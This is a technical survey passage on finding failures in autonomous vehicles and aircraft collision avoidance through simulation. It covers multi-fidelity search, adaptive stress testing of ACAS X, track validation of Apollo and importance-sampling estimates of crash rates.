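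They first ran 1,000 random scenarios at four frame rates and scored the driving from 0 to 1. For 92.5% of the scenarios, moving between neighboring frame rates changed the score by less than 0.05. They found no obvious feature, such as road shape, that distinguished the sensitive scenarios.

A list of 461 numbers describes each scenario. From these numbers, the Gaussian process predicted the scores of held-out scenarios far less accurately than always guessing the average score would. The researchers used default settings, though, and tuning might have helped. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, explained 83% of the variation. Their search therefore uses a forest of 100 trees as its surrogate model and measures uncertainty by how much the trees' predictions disagree.

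The program chooses a scenario by its predicted score at 60 frames per second, then picks the lowest frame rate whose predicted score is close enough to that one. It is meant to use the highest rate at least 10% of the time so that the search doesn't rely too much on runs at lower frame rates.

The researchers gave each search a budget equal to 100 full runs and repeated it 50 times. Averaged over the whole search, the multi-fidelity method's distance from the worst scenario was 16.8% smaller than that of ordinary Bayesian optimization and 36.7% smaller than that of random search. After the first sixth of the budget, it was ahead of ordinary Bayesian optimization in about 68% of pairings between the two. The difference was no longer statistically significant by the halfway point and had disappeared by the end. Lower-fidelity runs would therefore have helped a tester with a budget of 17 full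 runs, but not one with a budget of 100.

Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025) apply multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization to simulations and a few real-world experiments, but they use it to tune vehicle controllers, not to find failures.

### Predicting when two simulators agree

Close agreement between simulators on random scenarios can be misleading, because most random scenarios are safe. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios on both a simple and a detailed simulator. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and on 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of these were scenarios that passed on both simulators, and only 1.7% of scenarios failed on both. Some of the paper's breakdowns of these percentages are inconsistent, but on any reading, the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures that occurred on the detailed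 ones.

This is a problem for the linking equation, which has a single constant η for the whole search space. If two simulators agree closely on safe drives but poorly on dangerous ones, the gap term has to account for the whole difference, and the model can learn that term only from expensive runs near the failures.

Rather than predict robustness values, SimFusion uses a classifier, trained on scenarios that both simulators have run, to estimate the probability that they will give the same verdict. It runs a scenario on the simple simulator if this probability is above 0.8 and on the detailed one otherwise. An evolutionary algorithm then keeps the most dangerous scenarios and recombines them. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed. The "learned surrogate" method skips a run when a model trained on earlier results predicts the outcome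 with high confidence.

| Scenario and search time | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Learned surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of that simulator. It also found a wider variety of failures. When the researchers grouped all the failures into clusters, SimFusion's searches covered 88% to 100% of the clusters, compared with 60% to 83% for the detailed simulator alone.

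The classifier may account for less than half of this gain. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose between the two simulators at random was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. By that measure, random choice would have found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, accounting for about 20 of the 28 extra failures.

Training the classifier also takes a long time. For Autoware Mini, the paired runs took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one of the searches they were meant to speed up. Spread over six searches, this raised the average time per failure found in the braking scenario from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. Any change to the driving software could also make the classifier out of date, because the change might affect where the simulators disagree.

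SimFusion misses some failures because it relies on the simple simulator. The researchers took a sample of scenarios that had passed on that simulator and ran them on the detailed one, where 20% failed in the braking scenario and 16% in the highway scenario.

### Learning a cheap model from a few expensive runs

Sometimes no cheap simulator exists. Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, describe a tool called ARIsTEO that builds its own. It works in a loop:

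1. Run the real model once and fit a fast surrogate model to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search the surrogate for a counterexample, typically with 100 or more surrogate runs.
3. Run the counterexample on the real model.
4. If the real model passes, add the new data, refit the surrogate and return to step 2.

The surrogate differs from the ones used in Bayesian optimization. It predicts how the system's output develops over time, not just the final robustness value. A simple version has the form

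*y*(*t*) = *a*₁*y*(*t* − 1) + *a*₂*y*(*t* − 2) + … + *b*₁*u*(*t* − *d*) + … + *e*(*t*),

where *y* is the output, *u* is the input, *d* is a delay and *e* is the error. The program estimates the coefficients *a* and *b*. One run can provide enough data because every moment in it is an example.

Menghi and colleagues developed ARIsTEO for a satellite model from the company LuxSpace. Simulating 24 hours in orbit takes about 84 minutes and produces roughly 2.8 million time steps. The inputs are the temperatures of four components, each described by 16 control points. The basic requirement is that the satellite never points more than 2 degrees away from its target.

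The tests covered this requirement and two stricter versions, each with a wide and a more realistic range of temperatures. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six combinations, each time in about four hours and with only one pass through the loop. S-TaLiRo, the tool that includes Abbas and colleagues' method, searched the real model directly for violations of two of the requirements and found none in four hours.

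That comparison is weaker than it looks, because four hours allows only two or three runs of the satellite model and the researchers repeated each search just twice. S-TaLiRo's failure therefore doesn't show that violations were rare. ARIsTEO's success is still useful evidence that a surrogate trained on a single run can point to a real violation on the first attempt.

A proper statistical comparison on the satellite model would have taken about 50 years of computing, so Menghi and colleagues used five smaller models and based the budgets on the satellite model's timings. They repeated each search 100 times. On a version of the gearbox, ARIsTEO succeeded in 85% to 100% of searches, depending on the budget, and S-TaLiRo in 4% to 13%. ARIsTEO also did better on a fuel controller and, at most budgets, on a medical model. On two smart-home models the tools did about equally badly, succeeding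 in at most 13% of searches. The surrogate had to predict more outputs for those models, and their shorter runs gave it less data to learn from.

The user has to choose the form of the surrogate in advance. Menghi and colleagues ran 17,500 searches to compare 35 versions on the same five small models before choosing one. This comparison would be impractical on a system whose runs take an hour.

### Carrying a crash from one simulator to another

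A failure in a fast, low-fidelity simulator can be useful even if it doesn't recur in a slower, high-fidelity one, because a similar failure may occur there. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to search for that similar failure. In its main example, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. A neural network learns to make the car hit a pedestrian by controlling the pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors.

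The network first learns to cause a crash in the less accurate simulator. It then trains in the more accurate one, working backward through that crash. Training starts ten steps before the end, where only a few more actions are needed. Once the network can cause a crash from there, the starting point moves four steps earlier, and this repeats until it can do so from the beginning. The network may depart from the original crash if that works better. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a crash, the program rejects the example as an error of the less accurate simulator.

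The table counts simulation steps, since many of the training runs are short.

| Cheap simulator's simplification | Cheap steps | Expensive steps after transfer | Expensive steps without transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates every 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Measurements rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| No filtering of the pedestrian's position | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
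| Simple sensing instead of lidar | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

With the filter switched off, the transfer used 112,000 cheap steps to save 26,200 expensive ones, so it saves money only if an expensive step costs at least 4.3 times as much as a cheap one. In the lidar case, it would save money even if the two cost the same. Koren and colleagues report only one result per case, so chance may have influenced these numbers.

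Starting with the network already trained on the less accurate simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the more accurate one, to 2,840 in the rounding case. In other trials, however, the trained network found no failure, while a new network did. The researchers recommend trying the trained network first and starting again with a new one if it finds no failure.

They also tried the method on DriveSim, a detailed commercial simulator from NVIDIA. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, it found a crash in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. At that speed, running the first 265,450 steps on DriveSim would have taken 27 days. The car's controller was still a simple formula, so this shows that the method can work with a slow simulator, but not that it can find crashes with advanced driving software.

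Working backward requires a simulator that can start mid-run, which a road test can't do. The method also learns from one crash at a time. Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, point out that searches based on reinforcement learning tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found. Their multi-fidelity version tracks how well it has sampled each situation, but they demonstrated it only in a small grid world.

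Koren and colleagues acknowledge that some failures in the high-fidelity simulator may have no close counterpart in the low-fidelity one, and that starting the search from low-fidelity failures could make the unmatched ones harder to find. For example, a fault in how the software interprets lidar can't appear in a simulator that gives the software exact positions. To have a chance of catching such faults, a tester would have to reserve some high-fidelity runs and choose their inputs without using the low-fidelity results.

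## Aircraft collision avoidance and the most likely failure

The crosswalk search by Koren and colleagues is a form of *adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) first developed for aircraft. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed to replace TCAS, the system that large airliners have carried since the 1990s. Collision avoidance systems are the last safeguard against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. When another aircraft comes too close, the system issues an *advisory* telling the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision.

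A tester can make almost any collision avoidance system fail if the other aircraft behaves badly enough. For example, no advisory will help if a pilot suddenly dives at a nearby aircraft. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) therefore look for the most likely failure, rather than any failure or the most severe one.

### A new choice every second

Most searches described so far fix the whole input before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing chooses *disturbances*, the random influences on the system, one step at a time during the run. In the ACAS X study, a run was a simulated encounter of up to 50 one-second steps. The disturbances were each pilot's acceleration, vertical speed and rate of turn when not following an advisory. For two aircraft, that is up to 300 numbers per run, far more than the ten or so that a Gaussian process handles well.

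Each choice changes the situation in which the search makes the next one, which makes this a *sequential decision problem*. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the simulation at step *t*, *x*ₜ the disturbance and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) its probability in that state. The search tries to maximize

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ), provided that the run ends in a failure.

A failure here is a *near mid-air collision*, a breach of the separation rule that Corso and colleagues gave as an example (500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The search receives a reward at each step:

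- log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) at every step before the end;
- a fixed bonus *R* at the end if the run failed;
- −*d* at the end if it didn't, where *d* is the *miss distance*, the distance between the aircraft at their closest.

A failing run therefore has a total reward of *R* plus the sum of its log-probabilities. That sum is the logarithm of the product above, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely one. A disturbance with a probability of 0.5 lowers the total by 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 lowers it by 6.9, so one very odd maneuver reduces the total about as much as ten ordinary ones.

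The miss distance guides the search before it has found a failure, as a robustness value would. But the reward combines this distance with log-probabilities, so the choice of units matters. Suppose run A ends in a near mid-air collision and its log-probabilities sum to −40, while run B is more likely, with a sum of −15, but the aircraft miss by 600 feet. Without a bonus for failure, A scores −40 and B scores −615. If the tester measures distance in nautical miles instead, 600 feet is about 0.1, so B scores −15.1 and outranks A, even though B is safe. A failure bonus of 100 would fix this.

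The straight-line distance that Lee and colleagues used can also rank near misses wrongly. An aircraft passing 150 feet directly above another is 50 feet outside the vertical limit. One passing 510 feet to the side at the same altitude is only 10 feet outside the horizontal limit, yet its straight-line distance is more than three times as large.

### One iteration of the tree search

The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the search could not save a situation and return to it. Lee and colleagues instead controlled the *random seed*, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed in the same situation always produces the same disturbance, so the search can return to any moment in an encounter by replaying the seeds that led there.

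They chose the seeds by *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each node of the tree is a sequence of seeds tried so far, and each branch adds one more seed. The program keeps the average total reward of the runs that went through each branch. One iteration is one complete run:

1. **Descend.** Starting at the root, the program either tries a new seed or follows an existing branch. After *N* visits, a node may have roughly 0.5 × *N*^0.85 branches. If it already has that many, the program picks the branch with the highest value of *Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *Q* is the branch's average reward, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, and *c* was 100.
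2. **Expand.** On reaching a sequence that isn't in the tree, the program adds a node for it.
3. **Finish at random.** It draws random seeds until the encounter ends.
4. **Update.** It adds the run's rewards to the averages of all the branches it followed, and saves the run if it is the best so far.

Suppose a node with two branches is on its fifth visit. Three runs through the first branch averaged −400, and the only run through the second scored −440. Adding their exploration bonuses of 73 and 127 gives values of −327 and −313, so the program follows the second branch despite its worse average. If this run scores −200, the second branch's average rises to −320.

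After 2,000 iterations the root has about 320 branches, with an average of about six runs each. Unless the search concentrates heavily on a few branches, the tree determines mainly the early part of an encounter, and random seeds determine the rest. The program has to save the best run separately because the later part of that run will often have been generated at random.

Tree search treats seeds as arbitrary labels. Seeds 41 and 42 may produce different maneuvers, so it can't use a result from one to predict the other. Deep reinforcement learning instead trains a neural network to output the disturbance itself, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, and the network can apply what it learns to similar values. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) used this method on a simulated crosswalk and found more likely collisions than tree search did, with fewer simulator calls.

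Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) describe two drawbacks of the first version in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*. The network needed access to the simulator's internal state, and testers had to retrain it for each starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced it with a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps. Tree search remains the simpler choice when the tester can control only the seed, but a network makes more sense when the tester can set the disturbances directly and test many related situations.

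### What the search found

The table shows the four main searches. A start is one set of initial positions and speeds, which stays fixed throughout a search. In the last two rows, each iteration runs both collision avoidance systems.

| Search | Starts | Iterations per start | Starts that led to a near mid-air collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 2,000 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 1,000 | 25 |
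| ACAS X fails, TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 3,000 | 22 |

Several of the two-aircraft failures depended on the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. The two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X then reversed its advice, but too late.

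The most useful discovery was a failure involving three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, telling one not to climb and the other not to descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two nearby aircraft normally stays level while they fly around it. In some encounters, all three received conflicting messages and ACAS X gave them the same vertical speed, so they converged without separating in altitude. The development team already knew that pairwise coordination could cause this, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were both working on the problem.

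Lee and colleagues also compared tree search with direct sampling, which draws the pilots' maneuvers at random from the probability model. They gave both methods the same computing time on 100 starting configurations of two aircraft. Tree search found more failures as computing time increased, while direct sampling found none.

This baseline was weaker than ordinary random testing, which would also draw a new start for each run. Lee and colleagues quote FAA figures for a later prototype of about 1.7 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 simulated encounters, or one in 5,700. The tree search used 200,000 runs to find 18 failing starts, about 11,000 runs each. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulations may have differed in their sensors and pilots, and a successful search may have found many failures from one start. Still, a tester who wanted only one failure might have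 done well by drawing new starts at random. The study also didn't include a robustness-guided search, so it doesn't show how much the step-by-step approach improves on one.

### Failures that only the new system has

*Differential stress testing* looks for cases where a new system fails and the old one doesn't. The program runs two copies of the simulator with the same seeds, one containing each system, and adds up

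- +*R* if the new system fails, or −*d* if it doesn't;
- −*R* if the old system fails, or +*d* if it doesn't;
- the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both copies.

The tree search itself doesn't change, since it only needs seeds to choose and a reward to maximize.

In one encounter, an aircraft was turning while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. ACAS X told it to level off too late because it waits longer than TCAS does, to reduce unnecessary alerts. TCAS had warned both pilots earlier. A search for encounters that TCAS handled worse found one in which it issued advisories just as two aircraft were crossing in altitude. Obeying them brought the aircraft back together. TCAS then reversed its advice, the pilots' delay caused a second crossing, and the near mid-air collision occurred at the third. In the same encounter, ACAS X advised the pilots slightly earlier and did not reverse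 its advice.

The search saved the ten best paths from each start. It found 28 paths, from 10 starts, on which only ACAS X failed, and 39 paths, from 22 starts, on which only TCAS failed. Lee and colleagues consider this reassuring about ACAS X, the new system. Paths from the same start are often variations on one failure, so the number of starts is the better comparison. If the two kinds of failure were equally easy to find, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about 5% of the time.

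The same seeds also don't guarantee the same conditions. Once the two systems give different advice, the aircraft are in different situations, and the same seed can produce different maneuvers, so part of the difference in outcome may be luck. A tester could check this by rerunning both systems with many new seeds from the point where their advice first differs.

### The probability model decides what counts as likely

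The ranking of failures is only as good as *p*(*x* | *s*), and aviation has unusually good data for estimating it. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes encounter models built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical network generates the starting situation, and another generates the second-by-second changes.

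Even so, Lee and colleagues had to correct the ranking by judgment. Some of the failures they found involved a pilot in level flight who suddenly accelerated toward another aircraft. They considered these even rarer than the model implied, because real pilots receive a traffic alert before the first advisory and the simulator left out such alerts. The reward also doesn't account for the probability of the starting position, and in one failure the aircraft began in a configuration that they weren't sure real flights could reach.

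The simulated pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay, and the sensors had no noise. Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, criticizes validation studies of collision avoidance systems for giving only limited consideration to sensor errors and variation between pilots. A search in which pilots always comply can't find accidents like the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, where one crew followed air traffic control instead of the conflicting TCAS advisory.

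Katz and colleagues treat adaptive stress testing as a complement to other methods. Stress testing finds weaknesses, random or importance sampling estimates the failure rate, and flight tests check the simulator. Two major flight tests of the version meant to replace TCAS included 279 scripted encounters, all arranged to keep the aircraft safely apart.

The method also needs a system that the tester can restart thousands of times. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses tree search to plan stress tests of physical devices. Because wear is irreversible, the search can't return to an earlier point and try a different branch on the same device.

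### Ships and city traffic

Engineers have since applied adaptive stress testing to flight management software, cars, ships and language models. When they have no equivalent of the radar data, they often replace the probability model with rules about what looks realistic.

Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, argue that earlier reward functions produced implausible paths because they took too little account of the moments before a crash. Their tree search steers one vehicle through simulated Hong Kong traffic. Its reward function penalizes harsh acceleration, sharp turns and leaving the center of the lane, and rewards new kinds of collision. The search caused a collision in 85% of searches, compared with 75.6% without the added terms, so realism didn't make crashes harder to find. But the surrounding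 vehicles followed a standard driver model, so the 85% measures how often the search can cause a crash, not how often self-driving software fails.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, criticize tests of ship collision avoidance on similar grounds. When the search can change a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals, the ship may swerve abruptly or keep steering straight at its target. Their search instead sets up to five waypoints for each of two hostile ships, choosing a new waypoint only when the ship reaches the previous one. Each turn is at most 30 degrees, and the search loses reward for large changes between successive turns. However, it also gains reward for aiming at an interception course, so the ships' paths are smooth but the collisions are not necessarily likely.

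The recurrent network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 traffic situations it was trained on. Over five training runs it averaged 66.8%, while a similar network without memory averaged 65.2%. The second network's runs ranged from 58% to 71%, so the experiment doesn't establish that memory helped.

Each training run took 10 million decisions, or about 1.5 million simulated voyages at six or seven decisions each, and usually lasted more than five days on 64 processor cores. The researchers then changed the ship under test so that it avoided collisions by turning left instead of right, and the trained network's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. Training for another 10 million decisions, split between the two versions of the ship, raised the success rate to 55% on each.

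## Self-driving cars in simulation, on the test track and on the road

The driving failures described so far all happened in simulators, and SimFusion's experiments showed that two simulators often disagree about which scenarios are dangerous. A failure found by search matters to a developer only if the real car would fail in the same way. The most direct check is to repeat the scenario on a closed track with the real car, sensors and software.

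### A hesitating pedestrian

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this check with a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system. They built a digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, from lidar scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

They described the scenario in Scenic, a programming language for specifying random scenes. A Scenic program fixes some details and gives ranges for others, and each sample from the program is a complete test. In this scenario, the car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed at 1 meter per second, paused partway and walked on. Three numbers varied: the delay before the pedestrian set off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the pause (4 to 7 meters) and the length of the pause (1 to 3 seconds).

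A companion toolkit, VerifAI, drew the numbers, ran the simulations and computed robustness values. The specification required the center of the car to stay more than 2.5 meters from the center of the pedestrian, so the robustness value is the smallest distance between the two centers minus 2.5. The car's front bumper is 2.1 meters from its center, so the specification allows the bumper to come within about 0.4 meters of the center of a pedestrian directly ahead.

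The car broke the rule in about 2% of the 1,294 simulations. VerifAI can use optimizers, but here it sampled at random, which is enough for a failure this common. The study therefore tests how well simulation can be used to choose track tests, and it doesn't evaluate guided search.

The researchers chose seven cases for the track: two that failed in simulation (F), three that passed but had failing neighbors in the search space (M), and two that passed and were surrounded by other passing cases (S).

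| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Track runs | Closest distance on the track (m) | Track runs that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 4 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 4 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 2 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 5 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 3 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 3 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 2 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 |

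On the track, the car broke the rule in five of eight runs (62.5%) of cases it had failed in simulation, and in one of those five it hit the dummy pedestrian. It passed in 14 of 15 runs (93.3%) of cases it had passed in simulation. With only eight runs, the 95% interval for the 62.5% figure is 24% to 91%, and it may be too narrow because it treats repeated runs of the same case as independent.

Simulation still made the track time far more productive. With the F cases, the team found a violation every 1.6 runs on average. If it had picked track tests at random, only about 2% would have been cases that fail in simulation. Finding a violation would then have taken about 80 runs if 62.5% of those cases failed on the track and no others did, or about 13 if the others failed as often as the simulated passes did. Setting up the track took about eight people four hours, and another four hours was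 enough for only about 25 runs.

Of the scenarios that passed in simulation, only M3 led to a violation on the track. The simulated car had stayed farther from the pedestrian in M3 than in S1, which was supposed to be safer. M3's robustness value didn't indicate the risk, but the failures of neighboring scenarios did. A single violation is weak evidence, but it suggests looking at the results around a candidate as well as at its own score.

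### Where the simulator and the track differed

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The dummy rode on a motorized platform that couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended. At walking pace, a half-second error moves the pedestrian by half a meter, which is more than the 0.27 meters by which F1 had broken the rule in simulation. Long start delays were even harder to reproduce, so a second group of simulated failures wasn't tested on the track.

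The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. GPS errors, sparser simulated lidar and a different computer may also have contributed.

To separate these causes, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the real and simulated paths using the *Skorokhod distance*, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in position or timing. The distances ranged from 5 to 11, in units that combine meters and seconds. A rule that holds in simulation carries over to the road only if its margin exceeds this kind of deviation, and the widest simulated margin among the seven cases was 3.45 meters.

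Even the five simulations of one run differed from each other by 1 to 4 on the same measure. The simulator is deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A tester could simulate each candidate several times before booking the track, since a failure that occurs in every simulation is more likely to occur on the track.

Replaying the logs suggested why the car had broken the rule. In four of the six violations, Apollo's planner kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, the software predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Before the collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

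### Estimating a crash rate with fewer miles

A track test can confirm that a failure is real, but a developer also needs to know how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, put the crash rate of average US drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. They count an estimate as precise enough when its 90% confidence interval extends no more than 30% either side. With random tests that takes

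*N* ≈ (1.645 / 0.3)² / *p* ≈ 30 / *p*,

where *p* is the crash rate. In other words, the tester has to see about 30 crashes. At the human rate, that means driving about 16 million miles.

Importance sampling reduces the number by staging dangerous drives more often than they occur. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of drive *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the test. Then

crash rate ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum over all *n* tests of *c*(*x*) · *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

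where *c*(*x*) is 1 if the drive ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. Adaptive stress testing uses such probabilities to rank failures, whereas importance sampling uses them to add failures up.

Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is then 1 crash per 100,000 trips. A tester who stages the cut-in on half of 1,000 trips will see about 50 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. The tester would need 5.3 million random trips to match that precision.

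The method can fail without warning if the tester has overlooked a cause of crashes. Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in 50,000 trips without a cut-in, so that the true rate is 3 in 100,000. The test includes only about 500 such trips, so there is a 99% chance that none of them ends in a crash and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000. In the other 1% of cases, a single crash with a weight of 2 makes the estimate about 67 times too high, so the estimate is correct on average even though it is nearly always too low.

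### Traffic trained on critical moments

A real drive contains thousands of maneuvers, and its weight is the product of one ratio for each:

*W* = ∏ₖ *p*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ) / *q*(*u*ₖ | *s*ₖ),

where *s*ₖ is the traffic situation at step *k* and *u*ₖ is what the surrounding vehicles do. If the test traffic behaved unnaturally at every step, these products would vary so much that a few drives would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues keep the traffic natural almost all the time, which makes most of the ratios 1. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest threat makes a hostile maneuver with a probability chosen by a neural network. A simpler model picks the vehicle and the maneuver.

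Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't train this network well, because at most moments nothing the other vehicles do could cause a crash. The updates from those moments average out to zero over many drives, but they add noise on every drive. *Dense* reinforcement learning removes those moments and joins up the critical ones that remain. Feng and colleagues prove that this leaves the average update unchanged. Under an assumption they consider valid early in training, the update's variance also shrinks at least in proportion to the share of moments kept. In a separate experiment aimed only at causing highway crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

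When the aim is to estimate a crash rate, each crash brings the network a penalty instead of a reward. The penalty grows with the crash's weight, so it is largest for crashes that the test produces too rarely, and the network can reduce it by making those crashes more frequent. An early variant that learned from its own traffic underestimated the crash rate, because if it stopped producing some kind of crash, it got no more data about that kind. The final version therefore learns from separate traffic with a fixed 1% chance of a hostile maneuver at critical moments.

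The table gives the number of tests needed to reach the 30% precision target.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
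| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

These ratios count only tests, not the computation used for training, which ran on 500 processor cores. But a developer may be able to reuse the trained traffic. On the short highway, it also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model without retraining, using about 1,000 times fewer tests than natural traffic.

Feng and colleagues checked the short-highway estimate against 234 million simulated drives in natural traffic. At the crash rate they measured, those drives contained only about 37 crashes, so the check could miss an error of up to about 30%. The check is even weaker for individual types of crash.

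### Virtual traffic around a real car

The last two rows of the table come from tests of another Lincoln MKZ, running the open-source system Autoware, at two sites in Michigan. The car drove on an empty track while a computer simulated the traffic around it. Collisions with the simulated traffic couldn't hurt anyone, and the simulated vehicles could react to the car.

The much larger ratios don't mean that the method works better on a real car. With the detailed traffic model, the track tests would still have taken around 10,000 laps, more than a university group could manage, so the researchers switched to a simplified one. The crash rates they measured apply to that simplified traffic. The figures of 25 million and 21 million tests were calculated, since nobody could drive that many.

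The car also didn't have to detect the traffic, because a radio link sent it each virtual vehicle's position, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The tests covered the car's planning, steering and brakes, but they could not have revealed a failure to detect another road user, which apparently caused the collision at GoMentum. In a report to Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, lists validating augmented-reality testing among its research topics (NHTSA).

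### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that controls the traffic can always force a crash by coordinating the other vehicles against the car. In the highway experiment that rewarded only crashes, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles. In one result, a vehicle cut in from the right, a second moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, so the car could not avoid a crash. Critics can reasonably object that such a crash provides no evidence about the quality of the driving software.

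One reply is to limit how implausible the traffic may be. If each of three maneuvers has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000 at a given moment and they are independent, the combination has a probability of one in a trillion, so importance sampling would give the resulting crash almost no weight. But a plausible crash can also be unavoidable, as when another driver runs into a car waiting at a red light. A developer who wants to compare the car's crash rate with the human rate should count such crashes, because human statistics include them too, but should leave them out of a list of faults to repair.

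Removing them from that list requires an avoidability check, and regulators have written some. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, set a limit for cut-ins. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision when the other vehicle enters its lane is greater than

*v* / (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here *v* is the difference in speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the delay before braking starts (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). For a car going 60 km/h faster than the vehicle that cuts in, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or about 27 meters. A collision after a cut-in 30 meters ahead therefore counts as a failure by the car. If the cut-in is 20 meters ahead, the car may try to soften the impact instead of avoiding it, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people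 safer. The limit applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², the limit would drop to 1.29 seconds, and some excused collisions would count as failures. For vehicles with standing passengers, the rules use a gentler deceleration of 2.4 m/s², which raises the limit to 3.63 seconds.

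UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses models of human drivers instead. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, the regulation provides two models that separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios for three kinds of event. The automated system should avoid any crash that the model driver would have avoided.

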